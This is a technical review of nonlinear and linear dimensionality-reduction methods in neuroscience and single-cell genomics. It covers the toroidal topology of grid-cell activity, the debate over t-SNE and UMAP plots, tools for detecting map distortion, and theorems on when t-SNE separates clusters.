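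Kristensen and colleagues are right that no map, linear or nonlinear, can show by itself which features of the activity the brain uses. But many questions about maps don't depend on that. For example, a method can be right or wrong about whether a set of recorded points forms a ring, regardless of how the brain uses them.

### Motor cortex and newer methods

Fortunato, Bennasar-Vázquez and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear manifolds underlie neural population activity during behaviour*, argue that neural manifolds should be curved, because neurons respond nonlinearly and make thousands of recurrent connections. They report that a nonlinear manifold best captures the activity even when a monkey simply reaches outwards from a central point. This is compatible with the finding that PCA and MDS classify reach direction best, because a flat map can keep eight directions apart without fitting the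 exact shape of the activity.

Nonlinear methods seem to have a clearer advantage when animals move more freely. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats*, from December 2022, tests whether a decoder trained on one rat works on another. Laplacian eigenmaps did significantly better than PCA, and Isomap also found structure that matched across animals. This agrees with the prefrontal result, and the test is harder to pass by accident because the shape has to recur in another brain, where different neurons were recorded.

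Ma and colleagues used a method that falls between the two families. They recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys that grasped objects in the laboratory and also moved freely in a large cage, and used the recordings to predict the activity of 16 arm and hand muscles. They reduced the recordings to 12 dimensions with PCA or UMAP and grouped the points into clusters, which turned out to match tasks or phases of a task. They then fitted a separate linear decoder to each cluster. With two clusters, the method predicted muscle activity better than a single linear decoder fitted to all the data, and with 10 to 12 it outperformed a recurrent neural network. The relation between neural activity and muscle activity is therefore nonlinear across the full range of behaviour but close to linear within each part of it, so a linear method that works very well on one task can fail on another.

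*Probabilistic Geometric Principal Component Analysis with application to neural data* (2025) presents another compromise, a variant of PCA that builds its coordinates around a curved manifold, such as a ring, instead of around the mean. It uses the fit that makes the recorded data most probable.

All seven methods in the 2022 comparison also ignore time. *MARBLE* (Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues, 2025) points out that PCA, t-SNE and UMAP don't explicitly represent it. Shuffling the order of the recorded moments leaves the point cloud unchanged, so these methods can't distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise activity. The paper's own method describes the direction in which activity flows around each point. On recordings from reaching macaques and navigating rats, it decoded behaviour better than two other recent methods that learn from the data with neural networks.

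Researchers currently use both linear and nonlinear methods. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review from September 2025, says that PCA and related linear methods have played a key role in finding low-dimensional structure in motor cortex. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) recommends calling such structure a "population subspace" when it is approximately flat, and lists Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP among the methods that researchers often use to recover curved manifolds. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on recordings made from outside the skull, advises treating the nonlinear methods as exploratory and checking them against a linear baseline whenever the shape of a path matters to the conclusion. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, a navigation study from February 2025, used both kinds of method to read out the direction that a rat's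 brain represents from moment to moment. The researchers first selected the cells with clear tuning to direction. They then took the angle directly from a two-dimensional PCA plot, and also tried UMAP as an additional step after PCA.

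## The torus in grid-cell activity

Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. The cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module share the lattice's spacing and orientation but differ in offset. Theorists predicted that the joint activity of a module would form a torus years before anyone could record enough cells to check. When a team made the recordings, a UMAP plot showed a torus, but the team based its claim that the activity formed a torus on other tests.

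### Why theorists expected a torus

When a rat walks exactly one lattice step in either of the lattice's two directions, every cell in the module fires as it did at the start, so the module returns to the same state. All the module's distinct states therefore fit into one rhombus-shaped tile of the floor, and leaving the tile on one side is equivalent to re-entering it on the opposite side. Gluing each pair of opposite sides together turns the rhombus into a torus.

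That argument requires only that the firing patterns be regular. The theory of continuous attractor networks makes a stronger claim, that the connections between cells create the torus by allowing only a continuous family of joint activity patterns, whatever input arrives from outside. For grid cells, each pattern is a single bump of activity on a torus of cells, and signals about the animal's speed and direction move the bump. The theory therefore predicts that the torus should persist when the room distorts the lattice and when the animal is asleep. Feedforward models, in which the lattice comes from the cells' inputs, can also produce a torus while the animal explores, but they don't predict that it will survive unchanged in sleep.

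### From 149 cells to a doughnut

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded from three rats with silicon probes that pick up hundreds of cells at once. They found six modules and kept only "pure" grid cells, leaving out those that also respond to the direction of the head. Their best-known picture shows a module of 149 cells while a rat looked for food in a square arena 1.5 metres wide. They made it in three steps:

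1. Smooth each cell's spikes over about 50 milliseconds, drop the moments when the rat was nearly still, and rescale all cells to the same mean and spread.
2. Reduce the 149 firing rates to six principal components.
3. Reduce the six components to three dimensions with UMAP, using cosine distance, 5,000 neighbours and a `min_dist` of 0.8.

The result looks like a doughnut. As the rat moved through the arena, the activity moved smoothly over the doughnut's surface, and each cell fired in a single patch.

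There is a mathematical reason for keeping six components. To a first approximation, a hexagonal firing pattern is the sum of three waves across the floor, with directions 60 degrees apart. If the rat is at position x and the cell has offset b, the firing rate is roughly a constant plus

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos\big(k_i\cdot(x-b)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[\cos(k_i\cdot b)\cos(k_i\cdot x)+\sin(k_i\cdot b)\sin(k_i\cdot x)\big],$$

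where the vector $k_i$ sets the direction and spacing of wave i. The offset appears only in the weights. Every cell in the module is therefore a weighted sum of the same six quantities, and the activity of any number of cells fits in six dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is still two, because $k_3=k_2-k_1$, so the phases of two waves fix the third. Real firing fields are sharper than three waves can make them, and spikes are noisy, so some of the variance falls outside these six dimensions.

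A torus fits in three dimensions, so UMAP didn't have to cut it. But even a perfect doughnut-shaped picture could get only the holes right, not the distances. In the idealised module, all loops that run in one direction around the torus have the same length, while on a doughnut the loop around the inner rim is shorter than the one around the outer rim.

Gardner and colleagues measured the shape on the data before the final layout, rather than on the UMAP map. They explain that UMAP doesn't make it easy to quantify topology or compare experiments. Working before the final layout also meant they didn't have to choose starting positions or force the points into a preset number of dimensions.

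### Counting holes with growing balls

They used persistent cohomology instead. The method places a ball on every data point and grows all the balls together. At each radius, the balls merge into some solid shape, and the computation counts its holes. It records the radius at which each hole appears and the radius at which it closes, and draws the interval as a bar. The full set of bars is the barcode. (Persistent homology, a closely related computation, gives the same barcode.)

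For example, if balls grow around twelve evenly spaced points on a ring of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches 0.26, joining the twelve separate pieces into one loop. The loop closes at radius 1, when the balls meet in the middle, so its bar runs from 0.26 to 1. Noise also creates holes, but they usually close soon after they open, so a long bar is a sign of real structure.

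A torus should give four long bars: one for its single connected piece, two for its loops and one for its cavity. One loop runs around the central hole and the other around the tube. The cavity is the hollow inside the tube.

The computation is slow and sensitive to outliers, so the team first reduced the data. They kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, projected them onto six principal components, and selected 1,200 points from the densest neighbourhoods. They then computed link weights between these points much as UMAP does in its first phase, but instead of laying the points out, they turned the weights into distances for the barcode. The weights adjust to the local density of points, so the barcode is evidence about holes but gives little information about the original distances.

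The team estimated how long a bar could get by chance by shifting each cell's activity in time by a random amount and repeating the whole analysis, 1,000 times for each recording. Shifting keeps each cell's firing pattern but destroys the coordination between cells. In the open arena, all six modules had the four bars of a torus, and these bars were longer than any in the shifted data. The team calls this test a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

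Since other shapes can have the same barcode, the team also used the two loops to assign each moment a pair of angles that give its position on the torus. When they plotted these angles against the rat's location, the two axes met at 60 degrees, as they must for a hexagonal lattice. The great majority of cells each fired at a single spot on the torus.

### On the wheel track and in sleep

The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. This disrupted the regular firing lattice of individual cells, but the torus remained, and the cells kept roughly the same positions on it. The average distance between a cell's positions on the torus in the arena and on the track was 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees after shuffling.

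Gardner and colleagues used a statistical model of each cell's spikes to test whether position on the torus predicted firing better than the rat's physical position did. If the algorithm had merely imposed a torus on the data, physical position would probably have been the better predictor. To avoid fitting the same data twice, they took the torus coordinates from the other environment and left out the cell they were predicting. Position on the torus was the better predictor in five of the six modules, both in the arena and on the track. Each spike also carried more information about position on the torus than about physical position in five modules in the arena and four on the track.

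The sleep recordings matter most for the attractor theory, because a sleeping rat isn't moving through a room. The torus appeared in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four of six during slow-wave sleep. Cells again kept roughly the same positions on the torus as when the rat was awake.

Module S1 failed in both kinds of sleep. The team suggests that S1's 72 cells were too few. Module Q2 passed in both with only 65 cells, but its lattice is much wider, and later work suggests that modules with narrow spacing need more cells. Module R1 failed only in slow-wave sleep. When the team analyzed only the 69 of R1's 111 cells that fire in bursts, the torus reappeared.

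### When the recording mixes several populations

These results depend on analysing one module at a time. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, had shown why with simulated cells. If two populations respond to unrelated things, their joint activity combines both shapes. Grid cells from one module plus head-direction cells give a three-dimensional torus, with three loops, and two grid modules give a four-dimensional torus. Cells with no regular pattern interfered less, and the simulations still reliably recovered an ordinary torus when there were fewer than two such cells for every grid cell.

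Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, used all 483 grid cells from one of the 2022 recordings, a set that combined three modules and included cells tuned to head direction. They mapped the activity with UMAP and with CEBRA, which trains a neural network to place the points. Both methods gave what they call an "indiscernible shape". If each module contributes a torus, the full shape needs at least six coordinates, so no three-dimensional map could have shown it properly.

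The team then grouped cells whose firing had similar correlations with that of the other cells, without using the rat's position. UMAP and CEBRA maps of one group of 75 cells were still hard to read, but persistent homology, run on eight principal components, found three loops. One matched the direction of the rat's head, and the other two the axes of the hexagonal lattice.

The methods can be compared fairly only on these 75 cells, because the team didn't report a barcode for the full mixture. Grouping the cells was therefore as important as changing the method. The team also counted only pieces and loops, because counting cavities took a lot of computation and would have needed more cells. A three-dimensional torus should also have three cavities, so the barcode alone is incomplete evidence of such a torus. The match with head direction and position strengthens the case considerably.

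The same study addresses a concern about how the 2022 team selected its cells. That team picked cells because their firing formed a lattice in the arena, and cells chosen for a repeating pattern are likely to produce a torus there. Hermansen and colleagues instead grouped cells by their correlations in recordings from mice, including mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. They found the four bars of a torus even in the wheel recordings, where the mice could move only forwards or backwards. Each cell also had the same position on the torus during wheel running as in an open arena. A one-dimensional task can therefore produce activity on a two-dimensional manifold.

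### Are the distances right too?

A barcode can't show whether distances on the torus match distances in the room. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, tested this with the first steps of Isomap. Using open-arena data from 2022, they compared the shortest-path lengths between moments of neural activity with three kinds of physical distance:

- the distance between the rat's two locations in the arena;
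- the distance after moving both locations into a single rhombus of the lattice;
- the distance in that rhombus when a path may leave by one side and re-enter by the opposite side.

The third kind fit a straight line most closely. The team concludes that the torus represents physical distances faithfully, except for this wrapping around.

The three-wave model also predicts that short steps of equal length change the activity by the same amount in every direction. For a step of length d in direction φ, the squared change in activity is proportional to $d^2[\cos^2\varphi+\cos^2(\varphi-60°)+\cos^2(\varphi-120°)]$, and the bracket equals 3/2 for every φ. This match between distance moved and change in activity is unlikely to hold in every room, though, because walls, corners and landmarks can distort the lattice.

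Beylier, Joharinad and colleagues (2025) report in *Curvature as a tool for evaluating dimensionality reduction and estimating intrinsic dimension* that a UMAP map preserves these distances less well than some alternatives. Their score compares the curvature of the data before and after mapping. To measure curvature, they choose three points that are equally far apart, put a ball on each so that the balls just touch, and enlarge the balls until all three share a point. The enlargement factor is 1 on a branching tree, about 1.15 on a flat plane, and 2 for three evenly spaced points on a circle. Repeating this for triangles of many sizes gives a curvature profile. The score is the work needed to turn the data's profile into the map's, so lower is better.

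Isomap and IsUMap, which combines ideas from Isomap and UMAP, scored much better than UMAP on the grid-cell data. The test somewhat favours Isomap, because the test and Isomap both rely on shortest-path distances. Joharinad also helped develop both the curvature measure and IsUMap. The profile doesn't record which points form each triangle, so a good score doesn't guarantee that every point is in the right place.

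Isomap isn't a complete solution for grid cells. In their simulations, Kang and colleagues tried to recover the torus by running Isomap and then separating its output into independent components. This worked for an artificial square lattice but failed for the triangular lattice of real grid cells. They also had UMAP place the points directly on a torus, but even with the correct shape given in advance, the resulting coordinates corresponded poorly to the lattice.

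### What the result depends on

In their 2022 analysis, Gardner and colleagues tried different numbers of principal components and found the torus clearest with six. They conclude that a firm demonstration required some reduction in dimensions. They justified stopping at six with evidence that later components had little relation to the rat's position. This is reasonable for studying how the cells represent space, but it means the torus leaves out whatever the cells encode besides position.

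The team also used UMAP to choose the cells. To find the modules, they made a separate two-dimensional map in which each point was a cell, placed according to the repeating pattern in its firing, and then ran a clustering algorithm on the map. In one recording, this split what appeared to be a single module into two clusters. The team could catch this likely error only because they had measured the spacing and orientation of the cells' lattices. These were similar in both clusters, so they merged them.

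di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, measured how much the choice of cells matters. They replaced the yes-or-no verdict with scores from 0 to 1 for how closely the loops and cavities in a barcode match those of an ideal torus. For module R1 on the first day, the loop score was 0.75 with pure grid cells alone, but it fell to 0.23 when they added the cells tuned to head direction. In one session from module R3, adding these cells improved the scores.

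### Two challenges

Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, object that four long bars can't establish a torus, because a sphere with two rings attached, like a head with two ears, also has one piece, two loops and one cavity. They tell the two shapes apart with an algebraic operation called the cup product, which combines two loops. The result is nonzero only for the torus, where the loops cross and between them sweep out the surface around the cavity. On the sphere with rings, the loops are unrelated to the cavity.

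They applied this test to all 27 recordings from 2022, where a recording is one module in one session or type of sleep. Sorted by condition, the two verdicts compare as follows:

| Condition | Recordings | Four long bars | Passed cup-product test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wheel track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The open-arena evidence for a torus holds up well, but the sleep evidence is weaker than the barcodes suggested. A failed test doesn't rule out a torus, though. Ivshina and colleagues used only 500 points from each recording, and they mention small numbers of cells and mixed cell types as other possible causes of failure. On artificial tori with heavy noise, their test detected the torus in none of five trials with 150 points and in four of five with 250.

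The other challenge concerns what produces the torus. Di Sarra and colleagues shifted each recorded spike by a random amount. Shifts of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the module, destroyed the torus but left the hexagonal firing maps almost intact. The maps survived because these shifts are short compared with the three to five seconds a rat takes to get from one firing field to the next. The shifts that destroyed the torus are about as long as the cycles of two brain rhythms, theta and eta, so the team suspected that these rhythms help create it.

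They then simulated unconnected cells that fire independently. Adding rhythms to the firing rates gave barcodes much closer to the real ones. A torus in a waking animal is therefore weak evidence for an attractor network, since unconnected cells can produce a torus if they have the right firing fields and rhythms. The simulated cells' firing depended on the rat's position, though, so this model doesn't explain a torus during sleep. Rhythms may not be necessary. Kang and colleagues recovered the torus from about 80 simulated cells with noisy spikes and no rhythms, using 200-millisecond time bins, which average over much of any rhythm.

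The 2022 team does not seem to have published a reply to either challenge. Its original paper partly answers the first, because the team acknowledged that different shapes can share a barcode and also checked each cell's position on the torus. A sphere with two rings would not easily explain why each cell fires at a single spot on a torus with axes at 60 degrees, or why it keeps that spot from waking to sleep.

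The mechanism that produces the torus is less settled than its shape. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (Benas, Fernandez and Kropff, 2024) simulates a network with a one-dimensional attractor that also produces activity on a torus, so the torus doesn't prove that the network itself is two-dimensional. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a review from April 2026, nevertheless treats the geometry of population activity, including the grid-cell torus, as key evidence for attractor theories.

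## The dispute over maps of single-cell gene data

Unlike grid-cell researchers, biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells usually have no predicted shape to test, so they draw t-SNE and UMAP plots to see which kinds of cell a sample contains. These plots appear throughout the field's papers, and readers infer cell types and paths of development from them. They became the main public test of neighbour embeddings because of this widespread use and because Lior Pachter publicly urged the field to stop making them.

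### The case against the plots

*The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that the plots are counterproductive even for exploring data. The standard procedure reduces the gene counts to a few dozen components with PCA, then to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter applied it to cells from mouse embryos, mouse brains and laboratory cultures, and compared the maps with the gene data.

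They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data and on the map, then compared the two lists using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of all the listed cells that appear on both lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells, so most of a cell's neighbours on the map were not its neighbours in the data. PCA caused part of this loss, but the step from the PCA components to the finished map also changed most of the neighbours. The average distance for that step was above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than ten shared cells.

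The map also preserved the arrangement of cell types poorly. When Chari and Pachter ranked the types by their average distance from one another, the rankings on the map had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the gene data.

To test distances, they searched a mouse-embryo dataset for groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far apart. They found about 2.5 million such groups, some tightly packed and some widely spread, but the two kinds looked alike on the UMAP plot. In this dataset and one from the mouse brain, mapping multiplied the ratio of a group's largest distance to its smallest by between 4 and 200. Some increase is unavoidable for groups of more than three, because at most three points can be equidistant on a flat page. But eight points can have a ratio as low as 2.25 if seven form a regular heptagon around the eighth. Fitting a single group onto a flat page therefore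 doesn't require such large increases, although a real map has to fit in all the other cells too.

Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as showing that 10,000 cells would need at least 1,842 dimensions to keep every distance between them within 20 per cent of its original value. This overstates the lemma, which gives a number of dimensions that is enough for any 10,000 points. A particular dataset may need far fewer.

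Biologists often combine cells from different experiments and use a UMAP plot to check that the cells have mixed. Chari and Pachter's most practical evidence comes from testing this check on two sets of pancreas cells, which they merged with two competing methods, MNN and Scanorama. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the merged gene data. On the UMAP plots, however, the cells looked well mixed with MNN and separate with Scanorama, so a biologist choosing by eye would have preferred MNN for no good reason.

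They also point out that a plot can't independently confirm a clustering. Common software packages pass the same network of neighbours to both the clustering and layout algorithms, so their results tend to match even if the network represents the data poorly.

### The elephant

The best-known part of the paper is Picasso, a method that fits the cells to any outline the user chooses, such as an elephant or a flower, while preserving distances between cells about as well as t-SNE or UMAP. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input to a few numbers and rebuild the input from them.

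On three datasets, Chari and Pachter measured how well the elephant-shaped map correlated with the gene data, both in the distances between cell types and in the spread of cells within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first measure and better on the second. Since nobody would read biological meaning into the elephant's shape, they concluded that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary too.

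That conclusion follows only if the two scores measure everything that makes a map useful. If they leave out something important, the elephant's success shows a weakness in the scores.

### The reply

*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) takes the second view. Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison and also found that two-dimensional PCA did best on both scores and that the elephant did at least as well as t-SNE and UMAP. But they objected that both scores measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve.

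They then scored the same maps on two measures based on each cell's neighbours. Class accuracy, which is how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map correctly identify its type, was over 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP on every dataset and under 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Neighbour recall was over 15 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP and under 5 per cent for the other two. The low scores for the elephants show that their cell types overlap heavily, although Chari and Pachter had described them as distinctly grouped.

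No method reached a recall of 40 per cent, which is equivalent to a Jaccard distance of 0.75. A recall of 15 per cent is equivalent to 0.92, so the reply's figures agree with the original finding of distances above 0.7. The two teams disagree about how much the lost neighbours matter. Lause and colleagues argue that the cells that replace them on the map are close by in the data and usually have the same type. The accuracy scores support the claim about type, but they are weaker evidence that the replacements are close by, because a single type can cover a wide range of cells.

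t-SNE and UMAP also did much better on two scores that measure how far cell types form separate islands. On one of these, the silhouette coefficient, they scored much higher than the gene data itself. Lause and colleagues infer that distances between cells in so many dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. But a map that exaggerated the gaps between types would also beat the gene data on this score.

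The type labels are another weak point, because they came from clustering the same gene data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. To address this, Lause and colleagues simulated gene counts with known classes, based on one of the mouse-embryo datasets. PCA again had the best distance scores, and only t-SNE and UMAP separated the true classes. The simulation is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP can find classes that exist, but it doesn't test whether they would show false classes in continuous data, because the simulated cells were generated in classes.

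Both teams agree that two-dimensional maps distort distances, that nobody should trust them blindly, and that quantitative analysis should use more than two dimensions. *Optimal transport analysis of high-dimensional flow cytometry data in immuno-oncology* likewise uses UMAP for exploration but cites Chari and Pachter's figures as a reason not to cluster its output.

The two sides still disagree about whether to use the plots for exploration. Chari and Pachter would replace the all-purpose plot with displays made for one question, such as heatmaps of the genes that distinguish clusters, or tree diagrams of how similar the clusters are. Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to spot errors and form hypotheses, and then checking those hypotheses in the original data.

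The reply refutes the claim that t-SNE and UMAP plots are as arbitrary as a plot forced into the shape of an elephant. By design, it addresses only that claim, so the 2023 paper's evidence about merged datasets still stands.

### Which property does the user need?

Two gene datasets in the review by de Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak, show that the best map depends on the question. The first contains 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex. PCA and MDS showed its three major classes: inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neural cells. t-SNE and UMAP split the cells into about a dozen families but didn't show which class each family belonged to.

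The second dataset contains 20,300 cells sampled over about four months from primate brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. The first axis of a Laplacian eigenmap followed the tissue's development over time. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke this continuous process into clusters. A t-SNE plot would work well for listing cell families but could badly mislead a biologist studying development.

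Benchmarks from 2026 show the same trade-off outside gene data. *CHARM* (Li, 2026) compares methods on nine real datasets, including images, word vectors and cells. In the table below, neighbour overlap is neighbour recall with 50 neighbours. The last two columns measure how well each map preserves shortest-path distances, which Isomap is designed to reproduce. Triplet accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the map keeps the order of two such distances. Stress is the overall mismatch in these distances, so lower values are better.

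| Method | Trustworthiness | Neighbour overlap | Triplet accuracy | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.931 | 0.534 | 0.755 | 0.336 |
| UMAP | 0.928 | 0.515 | 0.749 | 0.373 |
| Isomap | 0.840 | 0.299 | 0.782 | 0.322 |
| PCA | 0.824 | 0.275 | 0.729 | 0.380 |

UMAP preserves neighbours far better than Isomap does. Isomap's advantage on path distances is modest and less consistent. On 13 synthetic datasets, UMAP had slightly better triplet accuracy (0.788 against 0.784) and Isomap had slightly lower stress (0.307 against 0.311). Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Li also tested a new method that did very well, but Li had used the same datasets to develop it.

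*A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (Takaeda, 2026) argues that neighbour scores are biased towards t-SNE and UMAP. A point's 15 nearest neighbours may be very close in a dense region but far away in a sparse one, and the scores ignore the sixteenth even if it is almost as near as the fifteenth. Takaeda instead takes all pairs of points closer than a fixed distance and correlates the ranks of their distances in the data with those on the map.

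On synthetic data with dense and sparse regions, recall was 0.25 for t-SNE, 0.21 for UMAP and 0.07 for PCA. The rank correlation over all pairs was 0.30 for t-SNE, 0.16 for UMAP and 0.70 for PCA. The rank correlation over close pairs only, which was meant to remove the bias, was 0.26 for t-SNE, 0.06 for UMAP and 0.09 for PCA. By that score, t-SNE still kept short distances better than PCA, but UMAP did not. In another test, seven clusters were connected in a closed loop, and t-SNE and UMAP each broke four of the seven connections. Takaeda's company sells one of the eight methods in the benchmark, and that method did best on several of the tests.

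A map can also score well on distances and still be badly distorted. In the density test, the method PCC had the highest correlation over all pairs but shrank the tightest cluster about 93-fold relative to the rest of the map. A rank correlation can miss this because it depends only on the order of the distances.

According to *DiRe-RAPIDS* (2026), a method can also raise its neighbour scores by faithfully reproducing noise. This weakness affects how to read *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* (Sidarta-Oliveira, Domingos and Velloso, 2026), which tests the standard procedure on 68 single-cell datasets. UMAP maps matched the neighbour relations in the gene data less well when PCA was applied first. PCA kept only about 36 per cent of the variance on average, which Sidarta-Oliveira and colleagues attribute to curved structure that PCA can't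 follow. But gene counts are also very noisy, and some of the variance that PCA discards is noise. A score measured against the unfiltered data would penalise PCA for removing that noise.

Noise can reverse the ranking of methods. *A data-driven framework for modeling the dendritic spine continuum* (Sharma, LeDuc and Zhang, 2026) maps the shapes of dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on nerve cells. Nonlinear methods preserved fine detail better than PCA on the main dataset, but PCA was more robust on a second dataset with lower resolution and more noise.

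### Finding the unreliable points on a map

A single score for a whole map doesn't say which parts of it to believe. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) introduces a program that judges each cell separately:

1. Take the half of all cells nearest to the chosen cell in the data before mapping, usually 20 to 50 principal components. List their distances from it on the map, in the order of their nearness in the data.
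2. Take the half of all cells nearest to it on the map, and list their map distances from nearest to farthest.
3. Correlate the two lists to get the cell's reliability score.
4. Shuffle each gene's values among the cells, map the shuffled data and score it in the same way, to find out what scores arise when neighbours are random.

If the map keeps the order of a cell's neighbours, the two lists are identical and the score is 1. If the map places a close neighbour far away, a large distance appears early in the first list and lowers the score. The program labels a cell dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th.

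Xia and colleagues tried this method on a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. It labelled 4.77 per cent of the cells dubious. The plot showed one type of neuron as two separate clusters, one of which consisted of dubious cells. The two had almost indistinguishable gene activity, so the split was probably an artefact. Raising the perplexity from 40 to 230 joined the clusters and reduced the share of dubious cells to 0.51 per cent.

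"Trustworthy" is a weak guarantee here, because a cell's score only has to be higher than most scores from random neighbours. The score also covers half the dataset, so it is a poor measure of how well the map preserves a cell's ten nearest neighbours. In the original *Hydra* plot, 92.84 per cent of cells were rated trustworthy, but a map can pass this test and still lose most of the cells' exact neighbours. Because the program compares the map with the principal components, it can't detect anything PCA has already removed.

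The distortions package, from *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026), shows how the map stretches the data around each point. It estimates how the map deforms a small circle on the data manifold and draws the result as an ellipse, as cartographers do for maps of the Earth. A large ellipse means the map has inflated distances there, and a long, thin one means it has stretched them mainly in one direction. In a test with two simulated clusters, one ten times as wide as the other, UMAP drew both at about the same size. The ellipses were larger in the narrow cluster, correctly showing that UMAP had enlarged it relative to the wide one.

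Ellipses can't show a tear, where close neighbours in the data land far apart on the map. To find tears, the package groups pairs of neighbours by their distance in the data and looks for pairs that are unusually far apart on the map for their group. It flags a point that has too many of these pairs. For example, when UMAP started from random positions, it split the natural killer cells in a blood sample into two clusters on opposite sides of the map. The package showed that the clusters shared many neighbours, so the gap between them was artificial.

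The package can flag distortions that some users would not consider errors. On a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton, it flagged the left and right shoulders, which are close in space but far apart on the UMAP plot. Sankaran and colleagues explain that UMAP seems to have followed distances along the skeleton and flattened it. The result is wrong for someone who wants straight-line distances but may suit someone studying the surface. Users also have to choose the thresholds for flagging tears, and there is no standard rule for this.

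The team also ran the package on t-SNE maps of 2,000 of the *Hydra* cells. With a perplexity of 80, the tears were in the gaps between cell types, which suggests that some of the sharp boundaries on the map are gradual transitions in the data. With a perplexity of 500, the main types blended into each other more naturally, but the map placed neighbours among the rarer cells at opposite edges of the plot.

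## Datasets that t-SNE provably misdraws

Biologists' tests for distortion examine one map of one dataset, whereas theorems can cover every dataset that meets stated conditions. Theorems show that t-SNE separates well-defined clusters under certain conditions, but also that it can produce a map with clear clusters from data in which all the points are almost equally far apart.

### When t-SNE separates real clusters

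In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) analyse early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the attraction between neighbours. They call data clustered if the affinity $p_{ij}$ between any two points in the same cluster exceeds a set minimum. For such data, they prove that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast into a small ball on the map, and that weaker affinities between clusters make the ball smaller. They don't prove that the balls end up apart, but argue that two are very unlikely to converge on the same spot from a random start.

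Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters also stay apart. Their conditions use distances. For some number γ, and a typical squared distance b for each cluster:

- every two points in a cluster have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of b;
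- every two points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b.

The clusters must also be few and not too small. Then, with at least 99 per cent probability, every point on the map is at least twice as far from points in other clusters as from points in its own.

These conditions allow clusters to be close together relative to their size. For round Gaussian clouds with variance 1 on each of $d$ axes, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although a typical point is $\sqrt{d}$ from its own centre. In 10,000 dimensions, those distances are 10 and 100. In a demonstration with ten clouds whose centres were half a radius apart, PCA merged the clouds and t-SNE separated them.

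The theorem applies to t-SNE with unusual settings. The exaggeration factor must be much larger than $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ for $k$ clusters and $n$ points. That expression is about 3,700 for two clusters and 10,000 points, whereas the standard factor is 12. The theorem also assumes Gaussian widths set without perplexity, and it describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, before the main phase begins. *EmbedOR* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a variant that first adjusts the distances according to curvature. The variant's map shows the separate pieces of the underlying manifold with high probability.

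These guarantees all assume that the data have clusters, so they don't establish that the clusters on a map are real. Linderman and Steinerberger add that if t-SNE with strong exaggeration draws k clusters, the data contain exactly k. But this applies only to data already known to be clustered, and researchers usually want to find out whether their data are clustered.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

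Bergam and colleagues show how little a t-SNE map reveals about the strength of clusters. Their proof rests on a cancellation. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between points i and j, and add a constant C to every squared distance. The probability that i picks j as its neighbour becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}
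=p_{j|i}.$$

The factor containing C cancels, so the probabilities at each width stay the same. Their perplexity also stays the same, so t-SNE ends up with the same width as before. Because t-SNE uses the data only through these probabilities, it produces the same map from the same starting positions.

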